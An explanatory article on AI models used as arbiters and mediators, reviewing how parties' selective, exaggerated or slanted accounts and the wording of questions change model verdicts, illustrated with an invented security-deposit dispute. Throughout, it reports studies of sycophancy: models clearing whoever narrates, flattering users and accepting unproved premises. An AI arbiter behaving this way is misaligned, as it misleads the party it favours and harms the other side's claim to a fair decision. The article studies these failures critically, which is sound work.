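# Strategic misreporting and one-sided framing of facts before language-model arbiters

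## What does a language-model arbiter know about a dispute?

A language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to the text it receives. Since 2023, judges, arbitration bodies and small companies have been trying out these models as arbiters, which settle disputes or help people settle them. An arbiter learns most of what it knows about a dispute from the parties, and each party does better if the arbiter believes its version. Some parties lie or leave things out, which is strategic misreporting. Others report the facts accurately but choose words and a tone that favor their case, which is one-sided framing.

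### What reaches the model

The operator of the system supplies instructions, which set the task and sometimes the law. Each party gives its own account of what happened and usually attaches documents such as contracts, invoices, photographs and messages. Some systems also let the model search the web. The model has general knowledge from its training, such as what plaster is and roughly what painters charge, but none of this concerns the particular wall in dispute. It cannot visit the building, and it sees a photograph only because one party took, chose and uploaded it.

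Operators often deliberately limit the arbiter to what the parties submit. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the model and the human arbitrator who reviews its work may consider only the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions. Renee Jackson, founder of the mediation company Dyspute.ai, explained a similar limit in MedAItion's *Meet Adri* by saying that a model confined to the case file is less likely to hallucinate, meaning to invent facts that nobody submitted. But the limit also means that no outside information can contradict the parties. If both of them keep quiet about a fact, or only one of them knows it and keeps quiet, the arbiter will not learn it.

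### Mediator, arbitrator, judge's assistant

An arbiter can have one of three roles, which differ in what makes the outcome binding. A mediator proposes terms, and a settlement binds the parties only if both accept it. An arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it, and a court can then enter it as a judgment. A judge's assistant summarises, researches or drafts, but only the judge's decision has legal force.

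These labels are a poor guide to how much the model matters in practice. Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, told Legal Futures (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*) that a model doing "research and case analysis" for a judge may influence the decision without making it, especially when the judge is short of time.

### Systems in use and on trial

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private arbitration provider in the United States, opened its AI Arbitrator to cases in November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system takes construction disputes between two parties who both opt in and argue only through documents. Each side files a statement with its evidence and legal authority. The model summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries. The model then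 analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither this analysis nor the draft award.

The American Arbitration Association deals with contested facts mostly by excluding the hardest ones. According to its FAQ, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the launch is restricted to cases without live witnesses or complex factual issues. Such cases can still depend on credibility, because two builders can file letters that contradict each other about whether a roof leaked before handover, and somebody then has to decide which letter to believe. The law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) conclusion that the documents-only limit removes every case that depends on witness testimony or credibility therefore seems too strong.

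The rules give the arbiter few means of deciding this. They provide for no hearing or questioning of the parties. They oblige the parties to behave "respectfully and honestly", and the association may stop administering the case of a party that does not. A case goes ahead even if the responding party files nothing, so an award can rest on one party's account. The parties' check of the summaries can catch a model's misreading of a submission, but not a submission that misdescribes the building, since the party who wrote it will confirm that the summary is accurate.

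How much the human arbitrator adds is open to dispute. The association calls its model mainly an analytical and summarising tool. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that "the whole concept of an AI arbitrator is to let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate the output. The share of drafts that arbitrators substantially rewrite would show which description is more accurate. In March 2026 the association added a Resolution Simulator for use by a single party (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A firm uploads its own submissions and receives a simulated, non-binding decision. The model then has only one side's account, which does little harm as long as the firm treats the result as a forecast and remembers that it is based on the firm's own submissions.

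Courts have mostly used language models as assistants. In September 2025, Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals, which hear over 10,000 cases a year, gave their magistrates a summarising tool built with the legal AI company Harvey. The tool sets out the facts and evidence each side relies on and lists the disputed issues, according to the Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*. It does not resolve disputed facts, which the magistrate decides after a hearing. People who represent themselves have had the same tool since 2 December 2025, according to the Singapore Judiciary's *Accessible justice in action*.

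In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot with a select group of judges and a tool from the start-up Learned Hand. According to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026), the tool produces summaries, research and drafts, and links all of its output to source material in the case file. LAist reported that judges were using it mainly in civil cases. The links let a judge confirm that a statement is in the file, but the judge still has to determine by the usual means whether it is true.

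England and Wales has taken a similar approach. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, commits judges to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reported that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output.

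Among mediators, Dyspute.ai's system, Adri, is the most autonomous. It interviews each party in a separate private chat about what happened, the key dates, the documents that matter and the outcome the party wants. It then immediately makes a first, non-binding proposal, and the parties vote on it, make counteroffers or wait for a revised version. A human mediator can watch everything and step in. Jackson says that Adri does no legal analysis and looks for common ground between the parties' interests, so it need not find out who is telling the truth. But Adri still bases the figure it proposes on what the two parties said in those chats. LLMediator, a tool from the University of Montreal, leaves a human mediator in charge and suggests interventions to that person, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *LLMediator Receives Major Funding to Transform Online Mediation* (2026).

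### A deposit of 2,000 euros

Jackson names the withheld security deposit as a typical case for her system, and Singapore's small claims tribunals hear disputes over residential leases of up to two years. Adjudicators in England and Wales handled 46,950 deposit disputes in 2024/25, about 1% of protected deposits, and cleaning was the most common cause, according to Property118's *Deposit disputes remain rare despite rising rents* (2025).

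In an invented example, a tenant leaves a flat after two years, and the landlord keeps the whole deposit of 2,000 euros. When the tenant took down a shelf, a patch of plaster the size of a dinner plate came off one of the bedroom's four walls. A painter has quoted 600 euros to mend and repaint that wall and 1,400 euros to repaint the other three. Nobody had painted the room for ten years, which the landlord knows but the tenant does not. Many legal systems make a tenant pay for damage but not for ordinary wear, so an arbiter who knew all the facts would probably let the landlord keep 600 euros at most. Each party can distort the arbiter's view of these facts in five ways.

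| Distortion | Example | Does it need a false sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The landlord writes that the room was freshly painted when the tenant moved in. | Yes |
| Omission | The landlord files the painter's quote and a photograph of the wall, and does not mention the age of the paint. | No |
| Exaggeration | The landlord writes that the plaster came off half the wall. | Usually |
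| Favourable wording | The landlord writes that one wall in four is damaged; the tenant writes that three walls in four are undamaged. | No |
| Confident tone | The landlord writes that the shelf "definitely" tore off sound plaster; the tenant writes "I think" the plaster was already loose. | No |

Exaggeration falls on the border between misreporting and one-sided framing. If a landlord says the tenant damaged half the wall and the damage is smaller, a photograph could prove the claim false, but "the tenant ruined the wall" is too vague to prove false. Tone can also be a borderline case, because a landlord who claims to be certain when he isn't has said something false about his own mind, though no arbiter could show it.

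The first three distortions are misreporting, meaning that the account departs from what the party knows. Omitting facts while saying only true things is called selective disclosure, and the landlord's version is an example. The tenant cannot easily correct it, because the tenant never knew when the painter last came. Wording and tone are different, since a party can use both while telling the arbiter everything it knows. The two sentences about the walls are logically equivalent, and choosing between such sentences for their effect is equivalence framing. Expressed certainty, or how sure a speaker sounds, can even work against the more honest party, since the tenant's "I think" may be an exact report of what the tenant saw.

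A duty of honesty like the AAA's works against a false statement if somebody exposes it. It is much less effective against a file that is true but incomplete, or against wording chosen to favor one side.

### Measuring the effect

To test whether misreporting or one-sided framing sways a model, experimenters usually give it two versions of the same case and compare the verdicts. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. If a model reads 100 deposit disputes, first in the landlord's wording and then in the tenant's, and decides 18 of them differently, the flip rate is 18%.

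That number means little by itself. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same text can produce a different verdict on a second reading. Suttle reports a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the text stays the same. If the verdicts in 15 of the 100 disputes flip on rereading, a flip rate of 18% is weak evidence that wording matters.

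Subtracting the noise rate from the flip rate understates the effect of wording. Suppose the model sides with the landlord with probability *p* on the first version of a case and *q* on the second. Two readings of the first version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two readings of the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A reading of the first version and a reading of the second disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which exceeds the average of the two noise terms by exactly (*p* − *q*)². So if the landlord's wording raises his chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the flip rate is only 4 points above the noise, at 50% compared with 46%. Comparing the landlord's share of wins over many runs of each version shows the full 20 points. It also shows whom the wording helped, which a flip rate does not. When the verdict is a sum of money, the change in euros is a more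 natural measure, because an increase in the landlord's award from 600 to 900 euros costs the tenant 300 euros without flipping the verdict.

The meaning of a flip also depends on the type of distortion. When two versions are logically equivalent, the model should give the same answer to both, so a change in its verdict beyond the noise is a fault. An omission, however, changes the information the arbiter has. If the landlord's file leaves out the old paint, even a perfect reasoner may award him more than it would with the full facts, and the flip then measures what he gained by the omission. A low flip rate is not good in itself, since a model that always sided with landlords would have a flip rate of zero.

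Ideally, we would measure how often the model gets the case right. We can do this for the bedroom wall because the facts are stipulated, but in a real dispute over facts there is often nothing to check against. Even a court's decision may be wrong, because the judge also worked from the parties' accounts and could have believed the wrong one.

Researchers sometimes give a model arbiter the facts in advance. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) built simulated mediations from 330 Chinese civil disputes and gave the model mediator a list of facts drawn from the record of how each dispute was resolved. The list stood in for the result of the mediator's own fact-finding. This is a reasonable way to study bargaining, but it leaves out the stage at which a party could have misled the mediator.

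## Does rewording the same facts change the verdict?

People often judge the same facts differently when the wording changes, and an arbiter might do so with the landlord's and the tenant's sentences about the bedroom walls. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people given this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain option, and only 22% chose it.

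Two wordings are a case of equivalence framing when a reader can derive each from the other without further information. In emphasis framing, the speaker chooses which facts to present. "The tenant pulled plaster off the wall" and "nobody had painted the room for ten years" can both be true of the same flat, but neither follows from the other, so a verdict may reasonably depend on which one the arbiter reads. Several experiments that claim to hold the facts constant mix the two kinds of framing, which limits what we can conclude from their results.

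### Turning the question around

The cleanest experiments keep the case the same and reword only the question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models judge short texts. The models decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a chatbot's reply gave usable help towards a forbidden goal, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. Each model judged every item twice, once when asked whether the text had a certain property and once when asked whether it lacked that property.

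GPT-5 gave contradictory answers about a reply to a user who wanted a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. When the question was whether the reply gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered yes and listed the specific design elements in it. When the question was whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 again answered yes, because the description was only high-level. The inconsistency rate is the share of such pairs in which a model answers yes to both questions or no to both:

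inconsistency = *p*(yes, yes) + *p*(no, no)

GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.67% of the 300 items of this type, or about 32. A model that answered by coin toss would contradict itself on 50% of them, and a model that always answered no would do so on 100%.

Averaged over the four tasks, the rate ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for LLaMA 3.2 1B. GPT-5 was at 5.77%, and GPT-4o, o4-mini and the largest open models were between 7% and 8%. The only two models above 50% were very small, with one and three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger of the two, Qwen 2.5 3B, had a high rate partly because it tended to answer no to everything. Larger models were not always more consistent, however. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. All 14 models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do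 better.

Random variation explains little of this for the best model. When Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, its answers differed on 0.8% of items. They ran this check only on GPT-5-mini.

These results concern the wording of the question, not of a party's account. In an arbitration, the operator or the human arbitrator usually writes the question, so the landlord cannot exploit the weakness directly, but the operator can trigger it by accident. "Has the landlord shown that the tenant caused the damage?" and "Has the landlord failed to show that the tenant caused the damage?" should get opposite answers but sometimes won't.

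A question that suggests an answer can hurt a model's accuracy more than a negated one. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on 54,756 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. Legal experts classified the message as a question about courts, not consumer rights. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it named the correct category and 48–62% when it named a wrong one.

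Kim and colleagues also tried attaching a slanted premise to a neutral question, for example by mentioning the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. Accuracy was between 67% and 85%, compared with 28–61% when the question itself proposed the wrong answer. If that holds for disputes, an operator's own leading questions would reduce accuracy more than a party's slanted remarks. But the models had to answer immediately in a few words, and a model that reasons first might behave differently.

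The most striking result in *Framing QA* is that no model answered every yes/no question correctly for even one case. This result is weaker than it looks because each case had at least 54 such questions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. The models averaged 52–61% on these questions, not much better than guessing, so they had little correct judgment for the framing to disturb.

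### Equivalent on paper

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect of wording. They gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between options A and B in an imaginary vote by all of humanity. In one prompt, the model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of people also chose B. In the other, B-choosers would die if more than half chose A, and everyone would survive if more than half chose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt, which stressed personal survival, and in 68.8% of answers to the second, which stressed a majority for B.

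Wang and Zhang tabulate the outcomes and conclude that the prompts are logically equivalent, which is nearly right (only the survival prompt specifies what happens at exactly 50%). But only the survival prompt states that A is safe, and only the majority prompt states that everybody lives if B wins. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they had little room to work out what was left implicit. The difference between stating a fact and implying it probably matters in disputes too. An arbiter can work out from "one wall in four is damaged" that 1,400 euros of the painter's quote covers undamaged walls, but the landlord's wording gives it no cue to do so.

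### Retelling the whole story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, came closer to an arbiter's situation by rewording the account itself. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict with a partner, relative or friend and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models read each post and blamed the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, produced 11 edited versions of each post that kept the underlying conflict. Three made surface edits, such as removing a background sentence or changing the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, and six added persuasion cues, such as a claim that friends agree with the narrator.

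A flip means the model's verdict on the edited post differed from its majority verdict over three readings of the original. The table compares flips with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor, the share of original posts on which the three readings did not all agree.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Changed viewpoint | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
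| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

They conclude that surface edits cause no more flips than noise. That probably understates the effect of the edits, because the noise floor counts any disagreement among three readings, while the edit test counts only whether one new reading differs from the majority. If a model strays from its usual verdict once in 20 readings, three readings will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a single new reading will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. Measured the same way as the edits, GPT-4.1's noise floor would be well below 3.9%, and its 7.3% flip rate under surface edits suggests that even a change in the weather alters a few verdicts. The effect of viewpoint is far above the noise on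 either calculation.

The flips were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, followed by verdicts that everybody was. Verdicts against the other person, which made up more than half of the total, were the most stable. In a close case, a model is near the boundary between two verdicts, so a small edit is enough to change the outcome. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva confirmed this by having each model judge 200 unedited posts 15 times. The more a model's verdicts varied across those readings, the more often edits flipped them. An operator could therefore find many fragile cases by running each file several times. Most flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

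### Does a change of viewpoint carry information?

One of the viewpoint edits retold the post in the third person, replacing "I" with "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with a plain question such as "Am I at fault?", and flipped 21.3%.

One could argue that some of these flips are reasonable, because someone who writes "I" has a stake in the outcome, whereas a third-person story may come from a neutral observer, who deserves more trust. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva grant part of this point, acknowledging that a rewrite can subtly change how much agency or intent a reader sees in a person's actions.

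But their results don't fit the argument well. The first-person rewrite keeps the same narrator and the same stake, yet it caused almost as many flips as the third-person one. Also, if the models trusted third-person stories more, narrators should have come off better, because people usually tell a conflict in a way that favors them. Across the two viewpoint edits, 1,852 flips took the narrator from cleared to blamed, and 1,254 went the other way. A tendency to side with the user would explain that pattern better, because a third-person story gives the models less reason to do so.

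The argument is weaker still in an arbitration. The file shows who submitted each statement, so the arbiter learns nothing about reliability from whether the landlord writes "I" or "the landlord". If the verdict changes with the pronoun, the arbiter has made a mistake. This matters in practice for the American Arbitration Association's system and the Singapore tribunals' summarising tool, because in both a model summarises the parties' statements before the decision is made. A summary usually turns "I" into "the tenant". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test summaries, but their third-person edit is a similar change.

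The 24.3% figure probably overstates the effect of viewpoint alone. The models received instructions tailored to each format, which replaced the forum's slang verdict labels with plainer ones. The viewpoint edits also rewrote entire posts, while a surface edit changed about one sentence.

### Pleading one's own case

Each persuasion cue adds something to the story, so the cues are not equivalence framing. In the three meant to hurt the narrator, the narrator expressed guilt, reported that most people disapproved, or admitted to having acted this way before. In the three meant to help, the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong, reported that everyone approved, or claimed that the other person always behaved like this.

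The cues meant to hurt the narrator did so. Reported disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Of the cues meant to help, accusing the other person of always behaving this way worked best, but insisting on one's innocence backfired and raised that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

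Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. Another possible explanation is that the edited stories lost signs of doubt and remorse as well as gaining a claim of innocence. They had told Gemini to delete anything that contradicted the new sentence, such as "Maybe I was wrong". Remorse is relevant to whether somebody behaved badly, but it matters less to who should pay for plaster, so the landlord might not suffer the same penalty for protesting his innocence, though he probably wouldn't gain much by it either.

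### Changing the instructions instead of the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the standard instructions into the system message, which operators use to tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5%. Giving the model the post with no instructions changed 55.0%.

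The instructions matter so much because they determine the model's task. Without them, the models acted more like supportive friends than judges. They assigned no blame in 21.0% of replies, and the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict had a milder effect in the same direction, producing more verdicts that blamed both people or neither. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that deliberating first makes a model less likely to blame one person alone.

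They conclude that instructions matter more than anything in the story, but the comparison is uneven. For the instruction tests they drew equal numbers of posts from each of the four main verdicts, so fragile cases were much more common than among the full 2,939 posts. Flip rates of 22–23% in this sample do not show a larger effect than the 24.3% for viewpoint. The 55.0% looks larger, but another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts, and in a check it agreed with human sorters only about half the time. No arbitration provider would run a model without instructions, so the more relevant finding is that moving the same instructions to a different place changed verdicts in more than a fifth of a sample with many close cases.

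Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an average flip rate of 19.4% on this sample.

### Slanted narration in court cases

The closest of these experiments to a legal decision is in *Framing Matters*. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with seven or eight billion parameters whether the petitioner or the respondent should win in United States Supreme Court cases. A model then retold each case to highlight values that favored the side the deciding model had not chosen. This flipped between 39.9% and 49.2% of the decisions, depending on the model, while a neutral paraphrase flipped between 18.5% and 25.0%. Two other edits, which changed how immediate or how vivid the consequences sounded, had little or no more effect than a paraphrase.

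Seojin Hwang and colleagues describe their edits as preserving the facts, but the slanted narrations fail the test of equivalence. In one example, about a social media post, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and neither phrase follows from the other. The experiment therefore shows how far a slanted retelling can move a small model. The slant always went against the model's initial choice. A landlord who writes about respect for property and a tenant who writes about normal life in a rented home would use the same method, but each would slant the account only in their own favor.

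### Do the proposed remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be objective. When Seojin Hwang and colleagues tried an instruction like this, the overall flip rate rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. They conclude that such prompts amplify framing. But a model that picks randomly between two options flips half the time, so the instruction may have just made the models' answers close to random. The result is weak evidence of how the same instruction would affect a large model.

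Their own method, VALIGN, adds an instruction to rely on core values and adjusts the model's internal numerical state. It pushes that state towards a pattern that represents the model's own stated values and removes patterns associated with vivid or urgent wording. Flip rates fell to between 13% and 21%, roughly what an ordinary paraphrase caused before the treatment. This is a real improvement, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. A lower flip rate also doesn't show that the decisions are more often right.

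*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses prompts alone to have a model answer a question, restate it in the opposite framing, write itself a guideline for treating both versions alike, and revise its answer. Lim, Kim and Whang tested this on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that measure prejudice against social groups. On one set, the gap in bias between positively and negatively worded questions fell by 92%. However, the correct answer in that set was always "unknown", because the questions deliberately left out the information needed to answer. Any method that makes a model more likely to answer "unknown" will therefore shrink the gap. An arbiter can't stop at "unknown", because even if it finds that the landlord hasn't proved his case, it still has to decide who gets the 2,000 euros.

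The gains were smaller on a set of open-ended questions. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the gap fell from 3.08 to 1.67 percentage points. A guideline and a revision alone reduced it to 1.92, so restating contributed about a quarter of a point. The full procedure takes four model calls per question.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on posts from the same kind of Reddit forum. They found that a model can write warmly to a user without deferring to them if it fixes its judgment before writing the reply. A mediator that talks to each party privately could use this method, but it would not remove the influence of framing, because the model forms its judgment after reading the party's words.

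For an operator who rents a model, the most practical option may be the paired-question test that Yerin Hwang's team used to find the problem. The team recommends it for auditing models, but an operator could also put both versions of the decisive question to the model in every live case and have a human decide when the answers conflict. For the better models in that study, that would be roughly one case in 15. The test requires one extra call per question. It catches only instability in how the model handles the question, so if the landlord's slanted account has thoroughly convinced the model, both answers will agree and the test will not flag the case.

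## What happens when a party leaves out or exaggerates facts?

Parties also choose which facts to report, and a selective account can mislead even an arbiter that ignores wording. In the deposit dispute, the landlord could truthfully write that plaster came off the bedroom wall when the tenant took down a shelf, that a painter has quoted 2,000 euros to mend the wall and repaint the room, and that if the painter does only one wall, the new paint won't match the other three. This suggests that the tenant caused 2,000 euros' worth of damage. But the landlord has left out that nobody had painted the room for ten years, so it was probably due for repainting anyway.

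### What silence should tell the arbiter

A careful reader asks what the landlord would have written if the missing fact had helped him. If he had painted the room just before the tenant moved in, he would probably have mentioned it and attached the invoice. Since he didn't, the paint was probably old. Lawyers call a version of this reasoning adverse inference.

How strong the inference is depends on how likely a landlord with fresh paint is to mention it. Let *q* be the probability of old paint before the arbiter reads the claim, and *m* the probability that a landlord with fresh paint would mention it. If a landlord with old paint never mentions its age, then:

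*P*(old paint, given silence) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*))

With *q* at 50% and *m* at 90%, silence raises the probability of old paint to 91%. But a landlord who bought the flat recently may not know when anyone last painted it, and one without a lawyer may not realise that it matters. If innocent reasons like these reduce *m* to 45%, the probability is only 65%. An operator could strengthen the inference by asking every landlord when the room was last painted, because a refusal to answer is harder to excuse than silence.

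The arbiter also has to detect that something is missing. A language model could do this, since it has the information that paint wears out, but many experiments suggest that models tend to accept the account they are given.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, on posts from the same kind of Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Where the forum's top comment blamed the narrator, the models cleared the narrator in 42% of cases on average. The figure was 51% in a later experiment by the same team, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one post from the first study, the narrator had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable",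 whereas a commenter pointed out that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

The models may have favored the narrator in these results, or they may just have more lenient standards than Reddit users. To find out which, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both sides of the same conflict in *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. Eleven models, including GPT-5, read the two versions separately and judged whether the narrator was at fault. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts, while coin tosses would clear both in 25%. In one conflict, a mother had called her daughter "young and stupid". GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story, while Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed the mother both times.

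Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on four newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. They tested each model on its public website and through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | API | Website |
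|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Random variation explains little of this, because 91.4% of the pairs got the same result in all three runs on the websites. Klem and Peters suggest that the websites' instructions to be warm and supportive may increase sycophancy, though they could not test this. They also suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese origin may partly explain why its result goes the other way. But the same company runs both DeepSeek's website and its API, so its origin can't by itself explain the 39-point gap between them.

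An arbitration provider would normally use the API and write its own instructions, so its system could do better or worse than the figures in either column. The website figures are more relevant to a landlord who pastes his claim into ChatGPT to see whether he would win. The answer may well be too optimistic, and could encourage him to reject a fair settlement.

### Flattery or an incomplete story?

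A model that clears both narrators may be favoring whoever it is talking to, or it may be judging from an incomplete story. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found evidence for the second explanation. When Wang checked the retold posts, 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings reduced the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. If the same reduction applied to all 11 models in *ELEPHANT*, their average would fall from 48% to about 35%. The newer models' rates in the table are probably also too high, since Klem and Peters used the same pairs.

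Retellings that leave out a damning fact are a flaw in a test of flattery, because a model that isn't given the fact has good reason to clear the narrator. When the model is an arbiter, though, these retellings may be more realistic than complete ones, since a real wrongdoer would also leave the fact out.

Models' tendency to please users also seems to play a part. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same conduct both in a reply to the user and as independent evaluators. Their replies were systematically more agreeable or non-committal than their evaluations. An operator can reduce this problem by asking the model for an independent evaluation, but that won't reveal facts a party has left out.

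Reasoning before answering may help too. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

### Can an instruction make the arbiter suspicious?

Asking a model to be more critical can make it wrongly clear fewer people but wrongly blame more. In a 2025 experiment, Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice "even if critical". GPT-4o then wrongly cleared 41% of the narrators the forum had blamed, down from 52%, but wrongly blamed 10% of those the forum had cleared, up from 5%. Llama 4 Scout changed more, wrongly clearing 8% of blamed narrators instead of 34% but wrongly blaming 77% of cleared narrators instead of 38%. The instruction mostly made Llama 4 Scout more likely to blame people, with little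 improvement in its ability to tell who deserved it.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task unrelated to disputes. Four models used a record to judge whether documents were up to date, and they missed faults when the record had a gap. When told that the record was incomplete or less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed because of the gap, and Claude caught seven of its eight. But false alarms also returned to about the same level as without the record. Gemma caught at most 5 of 24 faults however the incomplete record was presented. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

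An arbiter with a general warning that parties omit things might therefore distrust honest landlords as much as dishonest ones. The adverse inference counts against the landlord only on the age of the paint, which he would have mentioned if it helped him, and gives the arbiter no reason to doubt his photograph of the plaster.

### Premises that nobody has proved

A party can also build an unproved fact into a request. A model that just answers "How much should the tenant contribute to redecorating a freshly painted room?" has accepted that the paint was fresh.

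Models often accept such premises from people who want advice. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,777 statements that rested on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. *SyPS* (2026) also tests models on statements with unsupported assumptions. It shows that cues in the prompt, such as a user's distress or wish for approval, can make models more sycophantic.

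The 86% may be too high. GPT-4o labeled which replies accepted the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues found that its labels matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time. Klem and Peters used the same scoring instructions on replies to the Reddit posts and found much lower agreement. On the 83 replies where their two human annotators agreed with each other, the humans labeled 30% as accepting the narrator's framing, while GPT-4o labeled 52% that way.

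The result also applies only partly to disputes. Someone who writes that a partner doesn't care may want sympathy, and the model has nothing to check the statement against, whereas an arbiter has documents and must reach a decision. But many courts treat an allegation as admitted if the other side doesn't deny it, so accepting an unchallenged premise is sometimes correct. That convention works against the tenant here, who doesn't know when the landlord last painted and so can't honestly deny that the paint was fresh.

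### How models write slanted accounts

Many parties will probably have a language model write their submissions. The main question is then whether the model will leave out inconvenient facts it has access to.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested this in *JANUS* with 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised each scenario's six facts for the person deciding, once with a neutral instruction and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting families to join an insurance plan. The goal instruction did not ask the models to deceive anyone.

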